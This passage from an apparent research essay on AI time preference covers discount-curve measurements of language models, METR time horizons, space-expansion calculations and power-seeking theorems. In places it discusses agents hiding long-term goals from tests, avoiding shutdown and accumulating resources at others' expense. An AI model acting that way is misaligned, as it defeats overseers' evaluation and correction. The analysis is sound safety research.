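A control experiment separated the two causes. When the outer loop instead adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

Some agents cooperated without any outer loop. They used Q-learning, which here averaged the rewards that had followed each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had to start the agent with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and with its previous action set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

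Moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step largely prevented cooperation, because the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. But with 10 agents and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where adding population-based training had made readers' interests change faster and further.

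These agents were very simple. In the main experiments, an agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It had no model of the future and nothing we could reasonably call a preference for later rewards, yet it behaved like an agent with γ above 0.5. The experiments therefore show that γ = 0 in the learning rule does not guarantee myopic behavior, but they don't show how often large systems acquire long-term goals. Carlsmith notes that researchers also form an outer loop when they compare training methods and keep the ones that work, but he expects such loops to have much less influence than the training updates.

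### Finding a discount curve in a model's answers

We can try to measure a language model's time preference directly by giving it the same kinds of choices that psychologists and economists give people. We offer a smaller amount of money now or a larger amount later, and vary the later amount until the model switches its choice. At this indifference point, the two offers are worth the same to the model, so dividing the immediate amount by the delayed one gives the weight for that delay.

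Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now or a multiple of it after 1 to 60 months. They fitted an exponential curve, γ^t, and a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), to the resulting discount weights and compared the average errors. The table shows this method for an invented model with three indifference points.

| Delay | Amount worth $1,000 now | Weight | Hyperbolic fit (k = 0.02 per month) | Exponential fit (γ = 0.98537 per month) |
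|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1,250 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| 36 months | $1,700 | 0.588 | 0.581 | 0.588 |
| 60 months | $2,200 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.413 |

These values of k and γ minimize each curve's average error, which is about 0.004 for the hyperbolic curve and 0.026 for the exponential one. The hyperbolic curve clearly fits better, although the two curves never differ by more than about 0.04 in the table.

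The hyperbolic and exponential curves separate quickly beyond the measured range. At 50 years, the hyperbolic weight is 0.077, more than 500 times the exponential weight of 0.00014. At 1,000 years, the weights are about 0.004 and 10^−77. We can therefore learn very little about how a model would value the distant future from offers that extend only five years ahead.

A hyperbolic fit also predicts preference reversals, but this test can't confirm them because the smaller amount is always available immediately. A researcher would have to offer the same two amounts again with both payments moved further into the future.

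Choices about money are harder to interpret, because a model may ask for more later only because it has learned from its training text that money earns interest. *EconEvals* (2025) converts each model's choices between $100 now and a larger sum later into an implied yearly interest rate. It also tests whether a model can apply a rate it is given. At 10% with continuous compounding, for example, the model should switch from taking $100 now to waiting a year when the later sum reaches about $110.52.

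### What the measurements have found

In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. These results exclude models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic curve can be very steep at first. A hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential curve with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The hyperbolic weight is larger only after about 54 years, far beyond the delays in the test. To judge how patient a model is over the tested range, we need its value of k as well as the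 shape of its curve.

Estimates of k vary widely between studies. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-question test for people and found that models discounted less steeply, with k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and after about 77 days for people.

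Both the models and the questions differed, so we can't tell whether newer models are more patient or the 27 questions make them look that way. *EconEvals* compares two generations on the same test. At a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a lower implied interest rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose more consistently.

A single discount rate may also hide choices that follow no clear pattern. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller amount today or about $25, $55 or $85 later. A model with orderly preferences should choose the later amount more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models did not, including several that reason at length before answering.

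Instructions and wording also affect the results. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A patient answer under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a stable preference.

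Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account, offering them $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. If the money has to arrive within one to five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, however patient the model is. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Among the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A model can therefore appear to prefer later rewards because it failed to work out what will arrive in time.

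Researchers can also change a model's choices by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed vector, associated with long-term answers, to the activations in a middle layer of Qwen3-4B. At the most effective setting reported, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger settings made the model's writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a vector derived from verbal short-term and long-term answers also affects the model's advice on choosing between money now and money later. The test gives delays in days where possible, because "in a year" may carry other calendar associations. These experiments suggest that something inside the model influences how it chooses between short-term and long-term outcomes, but they measure only its answers to questions.

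### How far answers predict conduct

Survey-style questions, such as whether to take $1,000 now or $1,500 in two years, are reasonably good evidence about the financial advice a model would give to similarly worded questions from users, because its answer is the advice. They are much weaker evidence about how an agent would act over weeks of work. The model neither receives the money nor has to wait for it, and it may be giving the answer a sensible person would give.

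Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in detailed scenarios, though these decisions are still answers about imaginary situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that agreement between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on the available answers. When models could give a neutral answer to the general questions, their stated values matched their forced choices in scenarios more closely. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently did, and the correlation fell to near zero or below. These comparisons concerned values in general, but most discounting tests also force a choice, so their results can likewise depend on which answers are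 allowed.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models' preferences among many kinds of outcomes were stable. GPT-4o's rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, altered the punctuation or placed the questions among long software engineering records. The rankings are therefore less likely to be accidents of phrasing, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o would act on them when given a task.

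More recent tests come closer to measuring behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models from ten companies to carry out the tasks they chose, and in one test the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. This choice affects the model's output, but it measures willingness to do more work more than willingness to wait. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) puts models in a minute-by-minute simulation over many turns, so a model must keep waiting, whereas in a survey it only has to say once that it would wait.

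A stronger test would let an agent give up part of its score on a real task for a larger benefit later, and vary the delay and the size of the benefit separately. It should also measure the delay in both steps and days, since an agent could discount the two differently. If the benefit arrived after the agent's usual episode ended, the test could reveal a goal that extends beyond the episode. As with the gold coins, though, an agent that recognized the test might hide such a goal.

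### Why METR's time horizon does not measure patience

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely cited figure called the 50% time horizon, which is easy to mistake for a planning horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

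To calculate a model's time horizon, METR records how long humans take to complete each task and runs the model on every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

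The 16 hours measure difficulty, and the model itself may work for much less time. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long task must also be a single connected problem, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The calculation does not compare an earlier reward with a later one. An agent with γ = 0.99 per step would finish a 2,000-step task for a reward of 1 if the alternative were no reward. It would stop after one step if that earned a reward of 0.01, even though it would be just as able to do the task.

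A very patient system could also have a short time horizon because it makes too many mistakes on long tasks. Skill at long tasks affects what a system that cares about the distant future can achieve, since it has to carry out its plans. But a system with a 16-hour horizon could be completely indifferent to anything that happens after the task ends, or it could have a goal that extends over centuries.

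## Calculating whether a discounting agent would expand into space

Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources of an agent that settles other stars can grow only as fast as the region its ships have crossed, while geometric discounting shrinks their value exponentially. In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz (2011) argued that discounting must eventually outweigh this growth. He concluded that an agent with ordinary time preferences "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". He was right about discounting, but he made a mistake in the numbers, and his conclusion about expansion doesn't follow from them.

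### Polynomial growth against exponential decay

Goetz chose assumptions that favor the future. Settlers start at the center of the Milky Way, where stars are densest, and spread outwards at the speed of light. They use each star perfectly from the moment they reach it and never exhaust it. He treats the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light-years across with 100 billion stars, whose density falls steadily to zero at the edge. After t years the settlers hold about

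120t² − 0.0016t³

stars. The first term reflects the growing area of the settled disc, and the second the thinning of the stars. Goetz drops the second term, which changes the total by less than 0.1%.

Each star produces the same value every year. Goetz bases the discount rate on the average return on investment. He estimates that investments double in value every ten years, so the weight of a reward halves for every ten years it is delayed. The continuous discount rate is therefore a = ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 a year. The present value of all the value produced up to year T is 120 times the integral of t²e^(−at) from 0 to T.

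We can find this by integrating by parts twice. The first round gives

∫t²e^(−at) dt = −(t²/a)e^(−at) + (2/a)∫te^(−at) dt

and the second gives

∫te^(−at) dt = −(t/a)e^(−at) − (1/a²)e^(−at)

Putting the second into the first, we get

∫t²e^(−at) dt = −e^(−at)(t²/a + 2t/a² + 2/a³)

As t grows, e^(−at) shrinks faster than t² grows, so the right-hand side approaches zero. At t = 0 it equals −2/a³. The integral over all time is therefore 2/a³, and the share of it that arrives by year T is

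1 − e^(−aT)(1 + aT + (aT)²/2)

This share depends only on the product aT, so doubling the discount rate halves the time by which any given share arrives. If the settlers spread through a volume and their resources grow as t³, the integral over all time is 6/a⁴, and the bracket gains the term (aT)³/6.

### How much of the value comes in the first decade

Goetz reported a total value of 6,006, with 5,805 of it in the first ten years and the remaining 3.3% in the rest of time. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly calculated 24,008 for the first ten years out of a total of 720,667. Dividing both by 120, a factor Goetz left out and which doesn't affect the shares, gives about 200 out of 6,006. The first ten years therefore hold 3.3% of the value, and the 5,805 comes after them.

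Goetz defended his figure with a quick check. He reasoned that if value halves every ten years, about half of the total should arrive in the first ten. That is true of a constant income, but the settlers' income grows. They hold about 12,000 stars in year 10 and 48,000 in year 20. Year 20 has four times as many stars at half the weight, so it is worth twice as much as year 10.

| Resources held | Share of value in first 10 years | Half the value arrives by | 95% arrives by |
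|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | year 10 | year 43 |
| Growing as t² | 3.3% | year 39 | year 91 |
| Growing as t³ | 0.6% | year 53 | year 112 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for this discount rate. The Milky Way's disc is roughly 1,000 light-years thick, so settlers would still be spreading in three dimensions after a century of travel.

The correction moves most of the value from the first decade to the first century, but with t² growth, everything after year 1,000 still makes up only about 2 × 10^(−27) of the total. The settlers need 50,000 years to reach the edge of the galaxy. An agent with these preferences would care very little about whether its civilization survived beyond the first few centuries.

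A discounting agent might still expand. An agent that keeps a single star forever gets a discounted total of 1/a, or 14.4 star-years. The settlers in Goetz's model get 720,667, about 50,000 times as much. Another commenter, CuSithBell, made this point, and Goetz replied that an agent has to give up something else to expand. He was right, but his calculation leaves out what the agent gives up, so it can't show whether expanding is worthwhile.

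The advantage is smaller for settlers who leave from Earth, where there are only about four stars per thousand cubic light-years. A colony at distance d, reached at speed v, is worth e^(−ad/v) times as much as the home star. If ships travel at the speed of light, the colonies around all the surrounding stars are together worth about 300 times as much to this agent as the home star. At a tenth of that speed, they are worth less than a fifth of the home star, because the agent discounts colonies more heavily the later they are settled.

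### Clock time and subjective time

Goetz also considered minds that run 100 times faster than ours and discount by their own sense of time, so that value halves about every five weeks on the clock. His figure for this case is right. The first decade holds all but 2 × 10^(−27) of the value, the same fraction that lies beyond year 1,000 for a mind of ordinary speed, because aT is the same in both cases. Half of the value arrives within five months and 95% within eleven. The star nearest to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so for a mind on Earth both periods would end before any ship could reach another star.

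In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell (2011) estimated that an electronic version of a brain could think about a million times faster than a biological one. It would experience a decade in about five minutes, and light would seem to it to travel only 300 meters per second. Cannell expected civilizations of such minds to grow inwards, into smaller and faster computers, rather than outwards into space. If such a mind applied Goetz's discount rate to its own sense of time, a reward would lose half its value about every five minutes.

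An agent that thinks faster need not discount faster in clock time, because a designer can adjust γ for the shorter steps or set the discount weights by calendar date. A half-life of five minutes also has a precedent, since OpenAI Five had one of about that length in game time at one point in its training.

A reader of Cannell's post suggested that a mind that thinks a million times faster also lives a million times longer subjectively, which should offset its impatience. That would help if the agent discounted because it expected to die. If γ is fixed, a longer life only adds rewards so far in the future that their weight is already close to zero.

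Carl Shulman, who has written widely about the long-term effects of AI, raised a stronger objection in the comments on Goetz's post. An agent that discounts by its own sense of time could launch probes, go into digital storage while they worked, and wake up when the resources were ready. It would then experience almost no delay, even if the probes took 10,000 years. Another reader similarly suggested to Cannell that a traveling mind could slow itself down until the trip seemed acceptably short.

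Shulman's reply works for an agent of this kind, but it creates a new difficulty. In Goetz's disc, an agent that wakes after ten years has about 12,000 stars, and one that wakes after 50,000 years has 100 billion. Each extra year of storage adds resources with no subjective loss, so the agent sleeps until the galaxy is full. If space and the supply of stars were unlimited, it would never wake up, like Hutter's agent, which always gained by waiting one more cycle.

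Danger during storage would limit how long the agent waits. Suppose the agent faces a 1% chance each year that someone destroys it or takes its stars. If it wakes after t years, the expected number of stars is proportional to t²e^(−0.01t), which is largest at 200 years. The agent also has to trust its probes to work for it unsupervised. Storage offers no advantage to an agent that discounts by calendar time, because rewards lose value at the same rate whether it is awake or not.

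### Whether one probe is worth its cost

Under the break-even rule, an agent can justify waiting one more half-life for a probe's payoff each time the ratio of payoff to cost doubles. A payoff 10^20 times the cost amounts to about 66 doublings, so at Goetz's rate the agent can justify waiting about 660 years. The figures below are illustrative and assume a single payoff on arrival and no other use for the resources.

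| Value halves every | Wait for 1,000 × the cost | Wait for 10^20 × the cost | Distance covered in the longer wait at 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 years (0.1% a year) | 6,900 years | 46,000 years | 4,600 light-years |
| 69 years (1% a year) | 690 years | 4,600 years | 460 light-years |
| 10 years | 100 years | 660 years | 66 light-years |
| 5 weeks | 1 year | 6.6 years | 0.7 light-years |
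| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 5.5 hours | 600 million km |

With a ten-year half-life, several thousand stars are within reach. A probe traveling at a tenth of light speed takes about 42 years to reach the nearest one, and it needs to yield only about 19 times the value given up to send it. With a half-life of five weeks, no star is within reach at that speed, although a probe moving at nearly the speed of light could reach the closest few soon enough to be worth sending. With a half-life of five minutes, the agent would send a probe about as far as Jupiter at its closest.

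A ratio of 10^20 is large but not absurd. A one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, and the Sun radiates about 3 × 10^16 times that much in a year. But a star delivers its energy gradually, so the ratio depends on the discount rate. At a ten-year half-life, when the probe arrives, the star's future output is worth 14.4 years of starlight, or about 4 × 10^17 times the probe's energy. The longest acceptable wait is then about 580 years. At a five-minute half-life, the star's future output is worth about seven minutes of starlight, so the ratio drops to about 4 × 10^11 and the longest acceptable wait to a little over three hours.

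These calculations leave out several factors. The probe has to slow down at its destination, and its machines need time to build anything useful. It may also fail on the way. If its chance of success is 1%, the longest wait the agent would accept falls by nearly seven half-lives, or 66 years with a ten-year half-life. The agent must also care about what happens in a distant system, or be able to send something valuable back. But a probe that builds more probes could settle further stars, which would raise the payoff.

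Most importantly, the calculation omits that the agent may have better uses for the same resources. Cannell based his argument on this when readers questioned the link between fast thinking and impatience. He argued that a starship might double a civilization's territory in a few hundred years, but a population of artificial minds could double every few years without leaving home.

Suppose resources invested at home double every two years, and the agent values resources half as much for every ten years it has to wait for them. After ten years, an investment has grown 32-fold, which the agent values today at 16 times the original amount. The agent would therefore invest at home before spending its resources on most other things. A probe needs 42 years to reach the nearest star. In that time, the same resources invested at home would grow about two-million-fold, so the probe has to return more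 than that to be the better investment.

A payoff of 10^20 far exceeds this threshold. To match it, growth at home would have to continue for 133 years. At this pace, humanity's energy use would equal the Sun's entire output after only about 44 doublings, or 88 years. Better opportunities at home are therefore a good reason to delay a probe, but this reason weakens as growth there runs into physical limits. Cannell expects exponential growth to continue, and suggests that advanced civilizations might create new universes or energy from nothing. If he is right, the agent could do better by staying at home indefinitely.

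### Growth that keeps pace with discounting

Goetz considered several ways in which the future might still matter. Minds might speed up gradually, so that each calendar year brings more value than the last, or they might learn to get more value from each star. He rejected both because physical limits would soon stop the improvement. But he accepted, following a suggestion from Shulman, that unknown physics might permit exponential expansion through space, into other universes or into ever smaller structures. He also accepted that the value obtained from each star might grow exponentially forever if knowledge did.

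Exponential growth changes the result only if it is fast enough to offset the discounting. If value halves every ten years and resources double every eleven, each decade contributes about 6% less than the one before, and the total is finite. If resources double every nine years, each decade contributes about 8% more, and the total grows without limit. If an agent maximized expected value with no upper bound and gave even a tiny probability to this second case, that case would dominate every decision. Sending an ordinary probe would matter to the agent only if it changed the chance of endless growth.

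The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that exponential discounting applies here. In a comment on Goetz's post, he noted that the economist Robin Hanson's case for exponential discounting depends on an exponential interest rate, and that known physics prevents returns from growing exponentially forever. In Goetz's own model, for example, holdings grow as t², so their annual growth rate is 2/t, which is 20% in year 10 but only 0.2% in year 1,000. From year 29 onwards, that rate is below the 6.9% at which he discounts them.

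If the discount rate fell along with this growth rate, the weights would decline as 1/t² and cancel the growth in resources. Every year would then contribute the same amount, so the value would no longer be concentrated in the first century. A commenter called Steve_Rayhawk made the related point that investors who discount at the market rate may be responding to the returns currently available, so their behavior doesn't show that they care less about later events for their own sake.

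These objections weaken Goetz's claim that rational agents in general must ignore the distant future. Goetz replied that other forms of discounting are inconsistent, but if the weights are fixed to calendar dates, they can fall in any pattern without causing the agent to change its plans. Christiano's argument gives a designer a reason not to copy today's interest rate into an agent, but an agent that already has a fixed γ will keep discounting at the same rate after economic growth has slowed.

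Goetz also warned that an agent that did not discount the future might sacrifice most people alive today to make later expansion slightly safer, while a discounting agent would have no motive to do so.

### The Milky Way at 5% a year

Commenters also referred Goetz to *Against Discount Rates*, a 2008 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected only to pure time preference, which he compared to racial discrimination. He calculated that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, a civilization that fills the Milky Way 100,000 years from now has 10^(−2,227) times the weight of Earth today.

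No plausible benefit could make up for a factor that small. Even a benefit 10^80 times as large as the initial sacrifice, a ratio roughly equal to the number of atoms in the observable universe, would justify a wait of only about 3,600 years at this rate. But Yudkowsky's figure applies to a galaxy received all at once after 100,000 years. Settlers would collect value from the nearest stars within decades, so an agent with the same discount rate could begin an expansion that eventually filled the galaxy, even if it assigned almost no value to the later stages.

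Yudkowsky also criticized designers who handle an endless future by making an AI system plan only a thousand years ahead. He wrote that such a system would willingly cause the galaxy to explode as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later. A possible reply is that people living in the thousandth year would not want the galaxy to explode in the next one, so a system that cared about their wishes would avoid it. But a system whose goals did not include those wishes, such as one that valued only the number of stars, would have no reason to avoid causing the explosion.

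Geometric discounting is only slightly safer in this example. Unlike the system with the cut-off, a geometrically discounting agent that counted stars would refuse to destroy 200 billion of them for nothing. But at 5% a year, a reward 1,000 years away has a weight of about 5 × 10^(−23), so the agent would accept the loss of those stars at that date in exchange for about one hundred-billionth of a star today.

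The post's main new argument, which Yudkowsky credits to Shulman, is that an AI system with a 5% annual discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend its resources on reaching the past, for example by searching for wormholes. The formula that lowers value by 5% for each year into the future also raises it for each year into the past, so saving one person in 1600 would have been worth the lives of 1,226,786,652 people in 2008. Even a one in 10^30 chance of delivering a benefit to a date 1,350 years ago would be worth as much as the same benefit for certain today.

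The argument applies to an agent that assigns a weight to every date, including past ones. But an ordinary reinforcement learning agent's return starts with the next reward and has no terms for the past. If the agent traveled to 1600 and received a reward on its next step, that reward would have the same weight as any other next reward, so the agent would gain nothing from the earlier date itself.

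When a commenter on Goetz's post raised time travel, Goetz proposed discounting by distance from the present in both directions. Another commenter pointed out that this makes an agent inconsistent. Today it would value a benefit ten years ahead more than one twenty years ahead, but thirty years from now, when both dates are in the past, it would value the later one more. This reversal would affect its decisions only if it could change the past, which is the case the rule was meant to handle.

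### When risk takes the place of impatience

An agent with no time preference can face almost the same calculation if its achievements may not last. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2019) models this with a funder who has $1 million to spend. The funder can give the money to people in extreme poverty, which produces a benefit equal to about 3,000 years of healthy life, or use it to try to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Tarsney makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the money would raise humanity's chance of survival by 2 in 10^14.

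If humanity survives, ships begin to leave the Solar System in the year 3019 at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports an average of 300 million people. But events that make the funder's success irrelevant occur at a rate of r per year. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization anyway. Alternatively, another intelligent species might have appeared and settled the same stars if humanity had died out. The probability that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which has the same form as a discount. The expected value of the second option is

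p × ∫ [v_e + v_s · n(st)] e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v_e is the yearly value of life on Earth, v_s is the yearly value per settled star, s is the speed of settlement, and n(x) is the number of stars within x light-years. Time starts in the year 3019. While the settlers remain inside the Milky Way, n grows as t³ in the model, so the value of settlement is proportional to 1/r⁴, and dividing the hazard rate r by ten multiplies that value by 10,000.

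| Hazard rate r (per year) | Half-life | Value relative to the cash grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 690 years | 0.001 |
| 0.000182 | 3,800 years | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 years | 110,000 |

Reducing the risk of extinction is the better choice for the funder if the hazard rate r is below about 0.000182, or roughly 1 in 5,500 a year. Tarsney considers this rate fairly high for the distant future but within the range of reasonable speculation. If people never leave the Solar System, r has to be below 0.00000004, so the prospect of settlement raises the threshold about 4,500-fold.

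The threshold is not very sensitive to the size of the benefits. The 2023 version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares the same risk reduction with a health program worth 10,000 years of healthy life instead of 3,000. More than tripling the alternative's benefit lowers the threshold only to about 0.000135, because the value of settlement depends on the fourth power of r. An error in the rate matters far more. If we use Goetz's 6.9% a year for r, settlement is worth about 5 × 10^(−11) times as much as the cash grants.

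An exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial, but it may take a very long time to do so. Tarsney gives the example of proton decay, which physicists suspect but have not confirmed. If protons decay with a half-life of 10^30 years, the matter that settlers depend on disappears exponentially, and this loss must eventually outweigh any gain from further expansion. But the decay would have no practical effect on a plan that covers only a billion years.

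Unlike impatience, a hazard rate can be uncertain even to an agent that knows its own γ. This can change the decision, because the agent should average the outcomes at the possible rates, not the rates themselves. Suppose the hazard rate r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.0001. At the average rate of 0.00055, the risk reduction would be worth about 0.012 times as much as the cash grants, but averaging its values at the two rates makes it worth more than five times as much as the grants. Even a one-in-ten chance that r is 0.0001 would justify choosing the risk reduction.

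Expanding into space could also lower the hazards an agent faces, though not its pure time preference. A war or an asteroid that destroys one planet may spare colonies around other stars, so expansion could make everything the agent already has more secure. Tarsney leaves this effect out of the main calculation and keeps r constant, partly because future dangers may be as hard to foresee as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which nobody could have imagined 200 years ago. If settlement reduced r from 0.001 to 0.0001, the value of reaching the stars would rise about 10,000-fold.

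## What else decides whether artificial agents expand

An agent may want stars only for their matter and energy, which help with almost any other goal. Expansion also depends on whether the agent's discount rate stays the same and on which other agents exist. One patient agent among many impatient ones might be enough to settle space.

### Resources as a means to other goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival, better technology and more resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent that calculates digits of pi can use more computers, and an agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to defend the planet or to work out better plans for it. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep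 gathering resources to recheck that it had made 32, if no other action served its goal better.

The argument depends on how many resources expansion requires. Bostrom expects that with mature technology it will require few, because a single probe that copies itself could start settling a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. Without such technology, expansion may use more resources than it gains, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. Bostrom also notes that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing the technology.

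He rejects the idea that exponential discounting must eventually stop an expansion already under way. The resources a probe would gather 100 million years from now have almost no present value, but neither do the resources needed to send it, because the same discount factor applies to both.

For example, suppose a colony can reach the next star in 50 years and discounts value by half for every ten years of delay. The colony should send a probe if the star, when the probe arrives, will be worth more than 32 times the resources used to send it. This condition is the same in year 100 and in year 100 million. Goetz was right that an agent on Earth would care very little about the later colonies, but each colony would have the same reason to continue as the one before it.

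The two discounts cancel only if the wait between spending resources and receiving the benefits stays the same. For an agent that cares only about its home planet, the wait grows with distance because the benefits have to travel back. If the agent's discounting has a ten-year half-life, benefits worth 10^20 times the resources spent justify a wait of about 660 years. If each new star takes 50 years to reach and its benefits return at the speed of light, this agent stops expanding about 610 light-years from home. An agent with the same discount rate that values resources wherever they are would keep expanding.

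### How the value of open options depends on γ

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the state under the best policy, and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front scales the result so that a constant reward of 1 gives a power of 1.

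In their main example, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one, and each time it visits the other it must go straight back. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, their formulas give these values, measured in each room from a state where the agent can stay:

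| γ | Shut down | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Shutdown gives the agent one random reward, which averages 1/2, while the right-hand room gives it the better of two, which averages 2/3. An agent that counts only the next step finds the left-hand room just as good as the right-hand one, because it can reach the better state on that step. A more patient agent also counts the steps on which it has to leave.

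Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the layout, an action that leads to more options is optimal for at least as many reward functions as one that leads to fewer. The reward functions they count are those produced by taking any one reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards. The result holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but at γ = 0 the two counts can be equal. For example, if the rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, an agent with γ = 0 is equally likely to prefer left or right, since it compares only the rewards one step away in each direction.

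The theorem doesn't tell us how strong the tendency is at a given γ. To find out, we can use a simpler tree in which the agent walks down one of two corridors. The left corridor leads to one room, and the right corridor leads to a choice of two. The agent receives a fixed reward per step in the corridor for n steps, then a fixed reward per step in the room forever. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the two routes are worth

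left = (1 − γ^n)L + γ^n A

right = (1 − γ^n)R + γ^n × (the larger of B and C)

where L and R are the corridor rewards and A, B and C are the room rewards. If all five are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is better is:

| Steps in the corridor | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 57.8% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
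| 100 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 58.0% | 66.6% |

The extra room matters only if it lies within the agent's planning horizon. At γ = 0.95, an agent facing a 100-step corridor chooses almost entirely by the rewards along the way. Even a million rooms at the end of the right corridor would raise the probability that it goes right to only 50.3%, because no room can give a reward of more than 1 per step. The break-even rule still applies to an agent whose reward grows with the number of stars it holds, so a large enough reward at the end can make that agent choose a long corridor.

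Turner and colleagues have broader results for agents that maximize average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. Such agents tend to avoid ending up in any given state forever, and shutdown is usually such a state. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, which is their claim closest to expansion. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many agents that don't find the best policy.

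### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that these results don't show that artificial agents would try to take over the world. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use it to help people or save whales. Keeping options open may not require taking resources from others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

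Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so a designer could make the agent harmless just by adding states. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat these states as equivalent, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will pursue, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

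Rearranging rewards may also produce agents that nobody would build. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Similarly, training may make some reward functions far more likely than others.

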